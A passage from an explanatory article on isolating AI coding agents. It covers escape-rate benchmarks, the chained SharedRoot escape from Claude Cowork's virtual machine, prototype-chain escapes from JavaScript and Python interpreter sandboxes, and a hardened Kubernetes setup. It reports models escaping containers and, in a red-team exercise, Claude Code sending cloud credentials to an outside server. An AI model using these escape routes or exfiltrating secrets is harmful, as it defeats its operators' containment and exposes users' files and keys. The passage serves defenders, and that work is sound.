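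A low score doesn't always show a lack of skill either. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, well below the older GPT-5, but it gave up early in 92% of its failures. In some of those runs, it refused to continue without further authorisation.

### What the escape rates leave out

These percentages don't measure the chance that an agent will escape from Ana's container. The researchers put a weakness in every task, and each weakness already had a public exploit. Several depended on old kernels with flaws fixed years ago. The researchers also told the models to escape, and nobody was monitoring for suspicious behaviour.

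The benchmark therefore measures how often a model succeeds when a known weakness is present. An operator also needs to know how common such weaknesses are:

risk from known weaknesses = share of sandboxes with a weakness × success rate when it is present.

Suppose 5 in 100 sandboxes have a mounted Docker socket, and a model that tries to escape always succeeds when it finds one. The average risk from that weakness is 5%, but the risk is 100% for those five sandboxes and zero for the other 95. An operator can find out which group their sandbox is in by checking its configuration, but not from a model's benchmark score.

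The results don't show that a patched sandbox is safe, because the benchmark leaves out flaws that nobody has reported yet. The agents in OpenAI's July incident found such flaws in a package mirror. The benchmark also excludes attacks on the hypervisor, so it can't measure how much safer a virtual machine is.

The results show that operators can't rely on a model to overlook a basic mistake. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped in every completed run at the two easiest levels. Many runs cost only about $1, so an agent trying to reach a blocked file could make several attempts for a few dollars.

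### How Claude Cowork's virtual machine exposed a Mac

Cowork had the stronger kind of boundary, a virtual machine, but researchers at Accomplish AI still escaped it. They published the finding, which they call SharedRoot, on 23 July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, an agent in a local session could read and write files across the user's Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, even though the researchers had connected only one folder. No permission prompt appeared.

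The escape needed three weaknesses together:

| Weakness | What it contributed | What would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Guest settings let ordinary programs create user namespaces | Access to parts of the guest's kernel normally reserved for its administrator | Switching off that permission |
| The guest's kernel contained CVE-2026-46331 | A way to become the guest's administrator | A patched kernel |
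| The whole host file system was mounted with write access | A path from the guest's administrator to the user's files | Mounting only the chosen folder |

Cowork was supposed to let only the guest's administrator access the broad mount. The guest's kernel enforced that rule, so a flaw in that kernel was enough to bypass the rule. The researchers didn't have to break the hypervisor, because it was sharing the folder as configured.

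Narrowing the mount would have been the best of the three fixes. A new kernel removes only this flaw, and others could appear. If the host shares only the chosen folder, the guest's administrator can't open anything else without breaking the hypervisor. Accomplish AI also suggested making the mount read-only, according to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*. That would stop an agent from changing the Mac's files but not from reading its keys, and it would prevent Cowork from saving its work there.

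The kernel flaw has a severity score of 7.8, and TechRadar dates the fix to mid-June, about five weeks before the disclosure. Ana might update her Mac promptly and still not get the fix, because the guest has its own kernel, which ships with the product.

The finding also conflicts with Anthropic's description in May, which said that Cowork mounted the user's chosen workspace and the `.claude` folder, and that nothing else on the host was visible. According to Accomplish AI, the guest's administrator could see more than that, though the description may have been accurate for an ordinary program in the guest.

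Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't fix the local escape directly. The version of Cowork released afterwards runs sessions in the cloud by default, which keeps the agent away from the Mac's files. The Next Web reports that people who still choose local sessions remain exposed unless they harden the configuration themselves. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 macOS users had been running local sessions. The new default probably protects most of them, but it doesn't help those who chose local sessions to keep their files off other companies' servers.

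Anthropic had a better argument in an earlier dispute. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes a way to run commands as administrator inside Cowork's sandbox on Windows and remove its network limits. Anthropic replied that the attacker would already need to be running code on the host. Such an attacker can usually reach the user's files without Cowork. This argument doesn't apply to SharedRoot, which starts inside the virtual machine.

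Programs on the host can still attack a virtual machine. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) describes a flaw in which Claude Desktop started Cowork's virtual machine without properly checking that its disk image was unchanged. A program running as the user on a Mac could alter the image so that the program's code ran each time the machine started, with access to mounted folders. Rapid7 advises upgrading to a version later than 1.2278.0.

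### Why interpreter sandboxes are fragile

An interpreter sandbox has no separate kernel or hypervisor to contain an escape, so it works only if the script can never get a reference to a host object.

Isolating a script from its host is difficult in JavaScript because objects are linked. Each object normally has a prototype, another object from which it inherits shared functions, and the prototype links to other objects. A script that receives one host object may be able to follow these links to a function that creates code in the host's environment. Blocking the obvious functions by name doesn't help if the script can still reach them through another object.

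CVE-2026-22686 is a sandbox escape flaw in enclave-vm, a JavaScript library for running code written by AI agents. According to its public advisory, when a script's tool call failed, the library gave the script the host's original error object, which was still linked to the host. The script could use those links to run code in the host's process and reach the host's files, network and environment variables. Version 2.7.0 fixed the flaw.

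The flaw would have existed even if the library's ordinary results had been safe, because the object reached the script only when something went wrong. Developers therefore have to check every way a value can enter the script, including through errors and delayed results.

Terrarium, an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere, runs Python inside a JavaScript program, so Python code can access JavaScript objects. In CVE-2026-5752, Terrarium didn't isolate those objects from the JavaScript host. According to the advisory, a script could use their prototypes to escape the sandbox and run commands as administrator in the host process. Cohere hadn't released a fix when the advisory appeared, so the safest option was to stop running untrusted code in Terrarium.

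Terrarium normally runs in a Docker container, which limits the damage. The script would have administrator rights only inside the container, and would need another weakness, such as a mounted Docker socket, to reach the host machine.

A safer interpreter copies plain data, such as text and numbers, between the script and the host, and never passes the objects themselves. It still needs an operating-system boundary around it. The main web browsers, for example, run web pages' untrusted JavaScript in separate, sandboxed processes because their developers expect some scripts to get past the language's own limits.

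Interpreters are still useful for small jobs, since a script that only adds up an invoice doesn't need a shell or a file system.

### A hardened configuration

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with containers inside it to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges. Marchand and colleagues summarise this guidance and add that operators should treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

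The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project offers one way to build such a set-up for many agents. It adds a type of object called a Sandbox to Kubernetes, for running untrusted code in an isolated environment that can keep its state. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, combines it with other Kubernetes controls. The costs below are partly from his paper and partly what an operator could expect from the settings themselves:

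| Setting | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor, or Kata Containers, which gives each group of containers a small virtual machine | Escape through a single flaw in a shared kernel | Slower system calls with gVisor, extra memory and start-up time with Kata |
| A new sandbox for each session | One session's files or planted code reaching the next | Waiting for a sandbox, and installing packages again |
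| An ordinary user account with all capabilities removed | Use of administrator powers | Some network and debugging tools fail |
| No privileged mode, host networking or host mounts | The shortest routes to the host | Files have to enter and leave another way |
| A read-only system disk with a small writable area | Changes to installed programs | The agent can't add system packages during a session |
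| No Kubernetes token or other credentials | Theft of those credentials | A proxy or broker has to make authenticated requests |
| No outside network by default | Most ways of sending data out | Somebody has to approve each server a task needs |
| A fixed software image, with limits on processor time, memory and disk | Unexpected software changes and runaway programs | Somebody has to update the image, and large builds may fail |

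gVisor and Kata aren't interchangeable under the NCSC's guidance, because only Kata puts a hypervisor around each agent. A cloud provider may run the whole Kubernetes machine as a virtual machine, which protects the provider, but several agents on that machine could still share its kernel.

The Kubernetes Sandbox object doesn't guarantee strong isolation by itself. A separate line in its configuration selects gVisor or Kata. If the operator omits that line, Kubernetes uses the machine's default, which is usually an ordinary container. A reviewer can easily miss this weakness because the object is still called a Sandbox.

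Agent Sandbox can keep a pool of sandboxes ready, which shortens the wait but uses memory while they are idle. Podala Narasimha doesn't measure the delay, the slowdown or how well the design resists attacks, so an operator would have to time a normal workload under both gVisor and Kata before choosing. His example uses an early version of the project's interface, so the settings may change.

The proposed network policy lets agents use the cluster's DNS service. If that service forwards queries to the internet, agents could use them to send data out, as was possible in Amazon's code interpreter. The operator should limit which names the service will resolve.

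Keeping credentials out of the sandbox may be the most valuable measure in the table relative to the inconvenience it causes. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request disguised as routine work. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, little marked it as suspicious. Claude could not have sent the credentials if they had been kept out of the sandbox.

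Virtual machines also hide activity from an organisation's security software. Companies asked Anthropic why their monitoring tools couldn't inspect activity inside Cowork. The cause was the virtual machine's boundary, which blocks tools on the host from inspecting the guest. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. An organisation that depends on monitoring tools may have to install one in the guest as well.

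Ana doesn't need Kubernetes for one laptop. She could run the agent in a container with no extra privileges, inside a virtual machine with only `~/shop` mounted. If the tests need Docker, she can install a separate copy in the virtual machine, so that requests to Docker reach only that machine's files. The virtual machine will take longer to start than Claude Code's built-in sandbox, and she will have to update its kernel herself.

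As part of her acceptance test, she should also log in as the guest's administrator, list the mounted folders and confirm that `~/shop` is the only one from her Mac. An ordinary account in the guest might not see every mount, and in Cowork's case only the administrator could access the dangerous one.
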